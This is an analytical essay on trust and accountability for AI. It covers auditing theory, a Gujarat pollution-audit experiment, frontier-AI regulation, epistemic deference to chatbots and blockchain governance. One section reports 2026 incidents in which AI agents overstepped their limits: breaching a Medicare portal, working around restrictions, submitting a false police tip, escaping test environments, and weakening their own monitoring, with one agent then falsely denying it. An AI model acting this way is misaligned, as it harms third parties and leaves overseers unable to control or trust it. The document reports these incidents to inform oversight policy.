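People get angry at organisations, and Hawley thinks they can properly direct this anger at the individuals behind them, even unknown ones. You can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door without knowing who it was, in a way that you wouldn't resent the wind for blowing litter into your garden. If no individual is to blame, you can still be angry that you live in a society with unreliable institutions. She adds that individuals have no general duty to be reliable, so we need the idea of trustworthiness to mark the cases where they do have one. But we can simply demand that public institutions be reliable in whatever matters to us.

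Hawley doesn't regard her arguments as conclusive. They are probably hardest to defend when everyone followed the procedure and the result was still bad. For example, the regulator might approve the drug checker without testing it on people with kidney disease, because its rules never required that. The patient may have no official to resent, but she can reasonably want the regulator to compensate her and change the rules. It can do both even after everyone involved has retired. So an organisation can answer for a failure practically and legally, whether or not it can betray anyone.

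Hawley's view also makes a regulator look more like a model, since both are complicated systems with people behind them. The regulator's advantage is that the law can spell out what the people behind a regulator owe the public and punish them if they don't deliver it. How much this helps depends on how well the duties and penalties are designed.

### What audits are for

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on financial and other audits, O'Neill thinks audits should help people trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. She rejects the common claim that audits exist to increase trust. Customers who trust a dishonest bank would be better off if they didn't, so an audit that encourages that trust is not worth having.

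Opinion polls are little help in deciding whether to believe a particular doctor or journalist. O'Neill cites a 2007 poll in which 90 percent of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent said the same of journalists. Good evidence is hard to get because dishonest people have to hide their dishonesty. Professional investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents made the opposite mistake and refused a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease.

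According to O'Neill, accountability can help in two ways. Penalties give people a reason to behave well, and published findings give outsiders evidence. A system can do the first without the second. A long technical audit might frighten a company into fixing its drug checker but contain nothing the patient can use. Simple ratings can hide differences. School league tables, for example, are easy to read only because they treat exam grades in every subject as equivalent. Targets can also damage the work itself, as when hospital staff filling in forms are, in her words, "watching the boxes and not the patient."

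O'Neill finds it startling that public trust has mostly fallen during the decades in which governments and professions strengthened accountability. This is weak evidence that accountability caused the fall, because scandals could have led to both, and she accepts that real malpractice explains part of the fall. But the pattern should worry anyone who expects more auditing to increase public trust.

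Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. He calls audits "rituals of verification". An auditor can't re-examine everything an organisation does, so she often examines its internal controls instead, mostly through its records. The organisation then learns to keep records that are easy to audit. Such an audit could confirm that the drug checker's maker has a testing policy and that a manager signed every test report, without anyone asking the chatbot about a single pair of drugs.

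In *The audit society* (2000), subtitled "second thoughts", Power conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support. He also wanted research on whether the growth of auditing extended beyond Britain.

Power and O'Neill agree that audits can distort the work they examine and that more auditing needn't make anyone more trustworthy. But O'Neill fears that people will get no usable evidence and withdraw trust even from those who deserve it, while Power worries that a clean report can reassure people who ought to stay alert. Both could happen at once if, for example, an audit reassures investors but patients never read it.

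O'Neill is more hopeful that a better design could fix the problem, although somebody would still have to check the auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat had an audit system that fits Power's description well. From 1996, its High Court required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, but the state's pollution control board made little use of the reports. Because of this, manufacturers asked the court to scrap the scheme. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives", as quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

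By then the board had begun testing a reform with four economists. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the old system and the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. The safeguards were serious on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

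The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen.
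4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results were especially clear for airborne particles. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Honest errors would not cluster just below a legal limit, so auditors had probably invented figures low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible.

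The pattern held across all the pollutants:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False passes per 100 readings | about 29 | about 5 |
| Chance that a reported pass was false | 34% | 8% |

(The last two rows assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit.)

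A passing reading was therefore wrong about one time in three under the old rules and about one time in twelve under the new ones. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported fewer passes at the plants with the new rules, so the reform must have changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones. It did not end false reporting, since suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit.

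About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

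The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where readings were just above the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where they were over ten times the limit. More honest audits gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the board was likely to punish it severely.

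*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants". This overstates the experiment's effect on air pollution. J-PAL also reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audits whom.

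### How much of this applies to AI

The incentives in Gujarat can be written as a simple condition. Suppose a false report earns an auditor $g$ in future business, someone repeats the measurement with probability $p$, and an auditor who is caught loses $L$. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

$$pL > g.$$

When the chance of a repeat measurement, $p$, is 20 percent, the penalty, $L$, must be more than five times the gain, $g$. Random assignment and central payment reduce $g$, because a plant can't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Repeat measurements raise $p$, and accuracy pay raises $L$. The experiment introduced these changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect.

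Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and in every such market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor. Their results are a good reason to expect AI auditors to favour developers that hire them, but can't be used to predict by how much.

A pollution reading has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can repeat it at the same chimney. No comparable agreed limit exists for how often a drug checker may wrongly tell patients that two drugs are safe together, and two teams might test it with very different questions. A second team could check whether the first auditor reported its results honestly by rerunning the same questions on the same version of the model, but this would not show whether the questions were good.

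There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than polluting plants. The experiment involved more than 30 audit firms, but few organisations have the skills to audit a leading AI company, so auditors would be drawn at random from a small pool. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give auditors time to become friendly with the company.

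Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their cleaning equipment on those days. An AI company could similarly prepare a special version of its model for the auditor. To prevent this, auditors would need to test the version customers use.

### Who inspects frontier AI

The European Union has the arrangement most like Gujarat's reform. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can restrict their access to the European market and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The evaluators would work for the Commission, so a company could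 not replace them with more lenient ones.

However, the Act allows the Commission to inspect models but does not require it to examine every one. Some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research puts the companies' internal testing outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect the chatbot that the patient uses but might have no power over experiments with its successor.

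American states rely more on what companies report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws of New York and California. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a published framework, but it allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

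Neither law requires an outside audit. The company runs and pays for its own tests, and officials mostly see what it publishes or reports. Whistleblower protection helps because it lets an employee contradict the company's account. The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose 0.2 percent of it to a $1 million fine, and a larger company would lose a smaller share.

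Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in nearly every other audit market, the auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat had.

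Auditors' access will matter just as much. Auditors who see only documents can confirm that a company followed its own policy, which is the kind of audit Power criticised. If they can also test models and read internal incident logs, they could find problems the company missed or hid. Unless bad findings lead to penalties or required repairs, the reports could go unused, as they did in Gujarat.

### What companies report about their own agents

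In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves on websites and other software. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one case from June, an agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September.

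Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one of Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

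The police had the false tip all along, and somebody had marked it as spam, but the company had the records that could connect it to Claude. Outsiders therefore learn a lot from these disclosures that they would struggle to find out alone, but they can't learn how many incidents the companies overlooked or chose not to publish.

Independent investigators could estimate what share of its incidents a company discloses. Suppose they found 10 incidents without using the company's reports, and 8 of these were among the 19 it had already disclosed. That would suggest the company had disclosed about 80 percent of its incidents, and that the true total was around 24. The estimate assumes that the incidents investigators find are typical, but embarrassing ones may be harder to find. Still, it would serve the same purpose as the colleges' repeat measurements in Gujarat.

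Reporting deadlines won't necessarily close the gap, because they apply only to what the law defines as an incident. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a data breach that physically hurts nobody might not qualify. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. It is debatable whether that meets the definition, and OpenAI is the first to decide.

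Regulators have also responded to the disclosures. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed that agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. The US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and reportedly asked for documents about incidents and safeguards. Such powers let officials see more than a company chooses to publish. But if regulators mainly investigate companies that disclose incidents, other companies may decide it is safer to say nothing. To avoid this, regulators would have to punish hiding an incident more severely than the incident itself.

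### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

Even if regulators did all this well, the public might not trust AI any more than before. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, discuss two ways attitudes to institutions could affect attitudes to AI. People who trust their institutions may expect them to manage AI responsibly, but people who consider officials corrupt or biased may welcome AI as a cleaner alternative. They cite earlier research that supports both possibilities. One study linked trust in AI to attitudes toward governments and corporations, while another, on moderating online content, found that distrust of humans can increase trust in AI.

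Flanders and Nungsari used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of thinking that AI is good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors in every sample. Trust in particular institutions mattered only in some countries and groups. When the researchers sorted people into 11 groups by their other values, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 percent, so most of the disagreement was within groups.

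These results give little support to the idea that people simply transfer their trust from institutions to AI. They don't rule it out, because respondents said whether AI is good or bad for humanity, not whether they trust it. Such a survey also can't establish what would happen if a country improved its regulator. By O'Neill's standard, it matters more whether people trust the AI systems that deserve trust, and the survey didn't measure that.

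People also disagree about what regulators should aim for when they promise "trustworthy AI". Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, trace the lack of an agreed definition to four worldviews. Each suggests a different question about an audit of the patient's drug checker:

- The *technocratic* view treats trust as a matter of measurement. How accurately did the auditors count the checker's mistakes?
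- The *relational* view treats it as something that grows through taking part and dealing with others. Did patients and pharmacists have a role in the audit?
- The *critical* view sets trust against power. Who benefits if the public believes the result?
- The *pragmatic* view looks for everyday verification. Is there anything that the patient can check for herself?

Joubin holds the relational view that trust develops between users and AI applications and is not a property of a machine, according to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), a short account from her university. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that checklists and certification schemes build in particular ideas about trust, often individualistic ones. It draws instead on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others.

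*The epistemologies of trust* recommends a pluralistic approach that accepts the contradictions between the four views. A regulator with a limited budget would still have to choose between, for example, a more thorough test and one that patients can understand. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the regulator should first make sure the measurements are accurate. Under the old rules there, about a third of the passing readings would still have been false even if people living near a plant had helped run the audit and read the whole report.

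## What is lost when authority moves from the model to the rules and their keepers?

A patient who takes both tablets because of a chatbot's reply treats the chatbot as an epistemic authority, a source whose word replaces her own judgement. If she relies on a panel's certificate instead, much of that authority moves to the panel's rules and their keepers, the people who write, apply and change them. The model can lose authority only if it had some, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can have any.

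### Can a model be an authority?

Most of the debate goes back to Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which adapts an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz held that a legitimate government's orders replace a citizen's own reasons for acting rather than adding to them. Zagzebski argued that an epistemic authority's beliefs replace a person's own reasons for belief in the same way. If a doctor is more likely than her patient to be right about a drug, the patient should believe what the doctor believes and stop weighing what he remembers from a website. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*.

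Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for pre-emption, which appeals to track records. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no drug questions correctly, the patient would answer 700 correctly by herself, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 320 questions, and the chatbot is right on 285 of those. If she followed her own view on a random half of the disagreements, she would be right on only 825 of the 1,000 questions, compared with 950 if she always followed the chatbot.

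She could do even better if she knew when to overrule it. If she overruled it on 40 questions and was right on 30 of them, her score would rise to 970. Lange therefore prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the user weighs an AI's output alongside her other reasons. The patient should hold back from relying on the system if her question lies outside its validated field, if it shows bias or keeps making errors, or if a comparably reliable source disagrees. She should also hold back if she knows something that the system probably didn't consider, such as her kidney disease.

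Zagzebski's defenders can accept most of this. A record of repeated errors is a reason to doubt the chatbot, and nobody has to defer to a source she has reason to doubt. The disagreement is about the kidney disease, which bears on the drugs themselves. Lange thinks pre-emption is especially risky here because users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account.

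All this assumes that a chatbot can be an authority. One objection is that an authority must know or understand more than a novice, and a language model knows nothing because it has no beliefs. Mizrahi (2025) writes in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that the philosopher Rico Hauswald responded by changing the definition of an authority, rather than denying that models are authorities or granting that they have beliefs. On his account, people defer to a model when they take its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to believe. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald noticed that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs.

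Mizrahi rejects this for two reasons. If models are "bullshit machines", their outputs don't deserve this kind of respect. (Philosophers use "bullshit", after Harry Frankfurt, for speech that is indifferent to the truth.) And if models can't take responsibility for what they produce, they can't be authorities either. Hauswald answered him in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with a paper titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

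A station announcer who reads out train times without caring whether they are right is still worth believing if the timetable is accurate. Mizrahi's point about responsibility is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that the patient would be wrong to believe a chatbot with a good record.

Other philosophers take positions in between. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) deny in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI can have genuine expertise, but allow it a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell doubts that redefining the terms helps much. When deciding whether to rely on a model, he would treat it *as if* it were a human witness.

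A model can plausibly have authority over what a patient believes, even though it can't be held accountable for its mistakes. If a panel has final authority instead, she may lose some of what made the model worth consulting.

### Judgement that is hard to write down

A validator network can apply only rules that somebody has written and scores that somebody can compute. In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen explains how a similar restriction can make human experts worse. Experts overseen by the public have to justify their decisions in terms that outsiders can follow, but much of their skill lies in noticing things that only a trained person would notice. O'Neill had warned that these experts would invent reasons to give the public. Nguyen adds that they may instead comply honestly and make only the decisions they can justify to outsiders, so the public loses the benefit of the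 skill it needed from them.

A pharmacist listening to a patient describe her week might suspect that she takes her heart drug irregularly. No checklist covers this, but he could ask another question and learn that she doubles her dose after missing one. If his employer scored him only on whether his answers matched a database, he would have little reason to ask.

A model could lose the same sensitivity. A chatbot that reads the patient's whole message might add a warning about her kidneys. Validators that see only separate claims might reject the warning, because most people who take this antibiotic don't need it. A maker that wanted more certificates would then have a reason to train the chatbot to omit such warnings.

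Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more hopeful about writing judgement down. They cite estimates that only 5 to 20 percent of an organisation's knowledge exists in documents. Doctors, for example, record their diagnoses but not the hypotheses they rejected. In their view, the rest stays unwritten because people expect to gain too little from writing it down to justify the effort. They propose "Knowledge Objects", records that set out a pattern of reasoning, the evidence for it, the cases it covers and who has checked it. A senior engineer could then see how a coding assistant weighs speed against readability, and reject habits it learned from bad code.

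Cheaper records will remove the obstacle of cost, but they won't help readers who lack the training to follow an expert's reasons, which is the obstacle Nguyen sees. Both obstacles are real, but they affect different readers. A pharmacist could find a mistake in a record of another pharmacist's reasoning, but the patient probably couldn't. The danger Nguyen describes is therefore smaller when experts check one another than when a rule has to satisfy the public.

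Unwritten judgement is also often less accurate than it feels. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Meehl's exception was a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, which anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore. The patient probably gains from a scored rule on ordinary questions and loses when something unusual about her matters. A network could let a pharmacist override the rule in such cases, as long as somebody later counted how often the overrides were right.

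### A pass mark instead of reasons

Suppose a pharmacist tells a patient that two drugs are safe for her to take together because her kidneys clear one and her liver clears the other. If her kidneys begin to fail next year, she will know that the advice may no longer hold. She could not learn this from a certificate marked "passed", which would look the same before and after her kidneys began to fail.

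A pass mark also doesn't show how close the vote was. Relying on AI can also leave a doctor without reasons for a diagnosis. Lange describes a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed, and who stops using her own medical reasoning. A mathematician who relies on a proof too long to read is in a similar position, but at least the checkers have established that the theorem is true.

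People also often accept other people's verdicts without being given reasons. Peters points out that even entirely human science involves some uncertainty, because inductive reasoning can always go wrong. This is a fair defence of relying on a certificate with a good record.

The network should still disclose the reasons it already has. It can record how the vote split, which sources the validators consulted and which patients its tests included. A certificate might state that two of three validators accepted the reply, that none searched for case reports after March, and that the tests covered only adults with normal kidneys. Most patients would ignore this, but a pharmacist could use it, and printing it would cost almost nothing.

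### When nobody answers for the mistake

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if someone accepts responsibility for them. This is probably too strong a claim about belief, since a long record of correct answers is evidence even if nobody accepts responsibility for them. It is more convincing as a claim about what a patient needs after a mistake.

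A panel of validators can make it harder to find who is responsible for a false reply. A user who relies on the chatbot alone can complain to its maker. With a panel, one company writes the reply, another splits it into claims, the app's operator sets the threshold, somebody chooses the validators, and several other people run them. Each may be able to show that their part followed the rules. If the network pays validators for matching the majority, those that accept the false reply also earn a fee for it.

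An English lawsuit shows how hard it can be to hold a loose group responsible. *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025) describes the case of Tulip Trading, a company whose founder, Craig Wright, claimed to have invented Bitcoin. The High Court ruled in 2024 that he hadn't. Wright alleged that thieves had taken bitcoins worth £3 billion from the company. He argued that Bitcoin's main developers owed its users a duty of care and had to write a software patch to return the coins.

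The High Court found that owners could not realistically be said to entrust their property to a "fluctuating, and unidentified, body of developers". The Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that the developers owed the owners a duty, because only the developers were in a position to fix bugs in the software. Anonymous validator operators could defend themselves with the High Court's reasoning. The Court of Appeal's reasoning would apply better to whoever can change the panel's rules.

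One party can still be held fully liable when several share the work, however. Suppose a wrongly certified reply causes a patient $60,000 of harm, and six parties contributed to it. If each is liable only for an equal share, she has six claims for $10,000, and a lawyer may not find any of them worth pursuing. A law could instead make the company that shows her the certificate liable for the full amount and let it recover money from the other five. That company would then have a strong reason to find out who runs the validators.

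Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. A hospital could easily do this by having one pharmacist sign 500 certificates a day. The patient would have someone to blame, but the pharmacist would have had no time to read what she signed.

### Users who stop checking

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect people's trust in a chatbot. Participants asked questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. The researchers recorded whether participants opened the citations and asked how much they trusted the answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

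The result about random citations should worry anyone who designs a certificate, because it suggests that a sign of checking can raise trust even when it is meaningless. The lower trust among people who checked is harder to interpret, since they may have found poor citations or may have checked because they already had doubts. The study measured reported trust, not whether people acted on a wrong answer, and a citation differs from a panel's certificate. The experiment is worth repeating with real and meaningless certificates, while recording whether people phone a pharmacist.

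Experts can become less watchful too. Marchal and colleagues worry that people will lose skills as they delegate more thinking to AI, and that critical human review of AI may become obsolete. They propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. A hospital, for example, might have trainee pharmacists regularly work through cases without AI.

But a certificate would be of little use if people still had to check every reply just as carefully. People have limited attention, and a good panel could help them focus it where it matters. If the app displayed a clear warning whenever the panel rejected a reply, the patient would know when to phone the pharmacist. The hospital could also add a few replies it knows are wrong to the pharmacists' queue, with certificates attached, and measure how many the pharmacists catch.

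### Confidence in the rules, trust in their keepers

A *governance structure* consists of the people, rules and powers that determine who checks, how they check and how the arrangements can change. A network needs one even when its rules run automatically. De Filippi and colleagues argued in 2020, for example, that users' confidence in a blockchain depends on trust in the people behind it.

They named four groups of such people. Large operators, such as exchanges and mining pools (groups that combine their computers to add transactions to the ledger), can dominate a network. In September 2019, the three largest pools controlled almost half of Bitcoin's computing power. A few core developers decide which changes enter the software. Holders of a cryptocurrency can sometimes vote on its future, and regulators can make the network easier or harder to use.

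Most users never notice the people who keep the rules until something breaks. In 2013 two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed about which transactions were valid, and the network split in two. The largest mining pools agreed to return to the older version, abandoning one branch. De Filippi and colleagues observe that this was in effect a 51 percent attack, in which those who control a majority of the computing power override everyone else. The pools did it to rescue the network, but another group could use the same power for its own benefit.

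De Filippi and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 with a short history of the web, in which each technology moved the problem of trust without ending it. On the early web, strangers could publish anything, and fraud spread. Large platforms such as Facebook then policed what people posted, but users had to trust the platforms, which put profit first. Blockchains were meant to remove these intermediaries, but users now depend on developers and large operators instead.

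The 2025 paper also identifies a gap in governance by code. No company can write bylaws for every situation, so the law gives its directors general duties of loyalty and care, and a judge can decide afterwards whether they breached them. An organisation that runs only on code has no such judge. If its programmers failed to foresee a problem, its rules don't determine who should deal with it.

### The theft that Ethereum reversed

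The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain and raised about $150 million. Under its terms, the code took priority over any description of it. In June 2016 an attacker found that the program paid out withdrawals before recording them. By requesting the money again before the record changed, the attacker withdrew the same balance many times and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth roughly $50 million.

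The program had run as written, so some people argued that the attacker had broken no rule. Most investors called it theft. A delay built into the program kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue. People held polls on Twitter, debated in forums and voted with their ether. About 87 percent of the ether in that vote was cast for a reversal, but only a small fraction of all ether was used to vote.

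In July the developers released software that moved the money to a new program, from which investors could claim refunds. Most of the network adopted it. A minority refused and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

No single group could have reversed the theft. But the developers set the options, the miners and exchanges decided which ledger would matter commercially, and the small investors had an advisory vote. De Filippi and colleagues call this a "state of exception", a moment when ordinary procedures no longer settle what to do and influential people decide. Holders who disagreed could stay on the old ledger, but its currency was worth much less.

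If a panel certified the patient's drugs as safe and a new case report then showed they weren't, the network would face a similar choice. A dangerous certificate stays valid unless someone has the power to revoke it, but giving someone that power makes the patient depend on them to act quickly and to resist a drug company that wants a rival's certificate withdrawn. The network could limit the damage by letting the keepers revoke certificates but never issue them, and by publishing the reason for each decision.

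### What the patient gains

A company can change its chatbot without telling anyone, and outsiders may struggle to work out what changed, whereas a network can publish its rules. Suppose a network's rule requires four of five validators to agree and one of them to search recent case reports. A pharmacist could object that five validators from the same company are too alike, propose a different panel and test both on old cases. If the keepers accepted her proposal, everyone could compare the old and new rules. She could not propose and test a change to a model's parameters this way, even if the company published them.

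A panel can also take the final decision away from the company that profits from the answer. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* warns that central checking can lead to overconfidence in fallible authorities, whether AIs or experts. A network that lets rival checkers publish their objections is less exposed to that risk than one company's chatbot.

These gains depend on who can use the powers that the rules create. De Filippi and colleagues found that the wealthy dominate votes on most blockchains, while a few technical experts dominate the discussions outside them. Publishing the rules doesn't by itself give patients a voice in the votes or the discussions.

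ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that manages the internet's domain names, shows how outsiders can get power over the keepers. Critics had long complained that nobody could hold its board to account. When its contract with the US government ended in 2016, ICANN changed its bylaws to let an association of its member groups remove directors, reject changes to the bylaws and start reviews of the board's decisions. A validator network could give similar powers to hospitals and patients' groups, but it would need an organisation with legal duties, which many blockchain enthusiasts hoped to avoid.

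Some of these losses are easier to prevent than others. A network can print its reasons on the certificate, and a law can make one company responsible for the harm. It is harder to preserve judgement that nobody can score, or to keep people alert after a thousand correct certificates. Published rules help with neither, so a more open network may still need people who handle unusual cases themselves.

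### Four ways to answer one question

For the patient, the arrangements differ mainly in whom she could turn to:

| Arrangement | Whom can she question? | Who can overrule the reply? | Whom can she blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | The chatbot, though its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer | The maker, by changing the model | The maker |
| Panel of programs with anonymous operators | None of the voters | Anyone whom the rules allow to revoke a certificate | The maker and the app's operator, and the validators' operators if she can find them |
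| Panel of three named pharmacists | Each pharmacist | A professional board, if she can appeal to one | The pharmacists and their employer |
| Chatbot with a regulator's approval | The regulator's staff, about the approval but not about her reply | The regulator, by ordering a warning or withdrawing the product | The maker, and the regulator if the law allows it |

Suppose the combination is safe for most people but dangerous for her, because her kidneys clear the antibiotic too slowly. The chatbot might catch the danger if she mentioned her kidney disease. A panel of programs that checked only the separate claims would probably miss it. The pharmacists could ask her about her kidneys. The regulator might have approved the chatbot only for people with healthy kidneys, in a document she never saw.

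The order changes if the danger applies to everyone and is discovered a month later. The regulator can warn every user at once and force the maker to act. A network can revoke its certificates just as quickly if its rules allow that and it can still reach the people who received them. Three pharmacists might remember to phone this patient, but they couldn't warn the thousands of others who asked the same question elsewhere.

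A hospital could combine these arrangements. The chatbot would write the replies, a panel of programs would check them, and a named pharmacist would handle every reply the panel rejected and every patient with an unusual condition. The hospital would accept liability for every reply. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions a day and a pharmacist spends four minutes on each one referred. If 100 are referred, the work takes just under seven hours, about one pharmacist's day. If the panel rejected 42 percent of replies, as the three-model panel did in Naik's test, the hospital would need four pharmacists.
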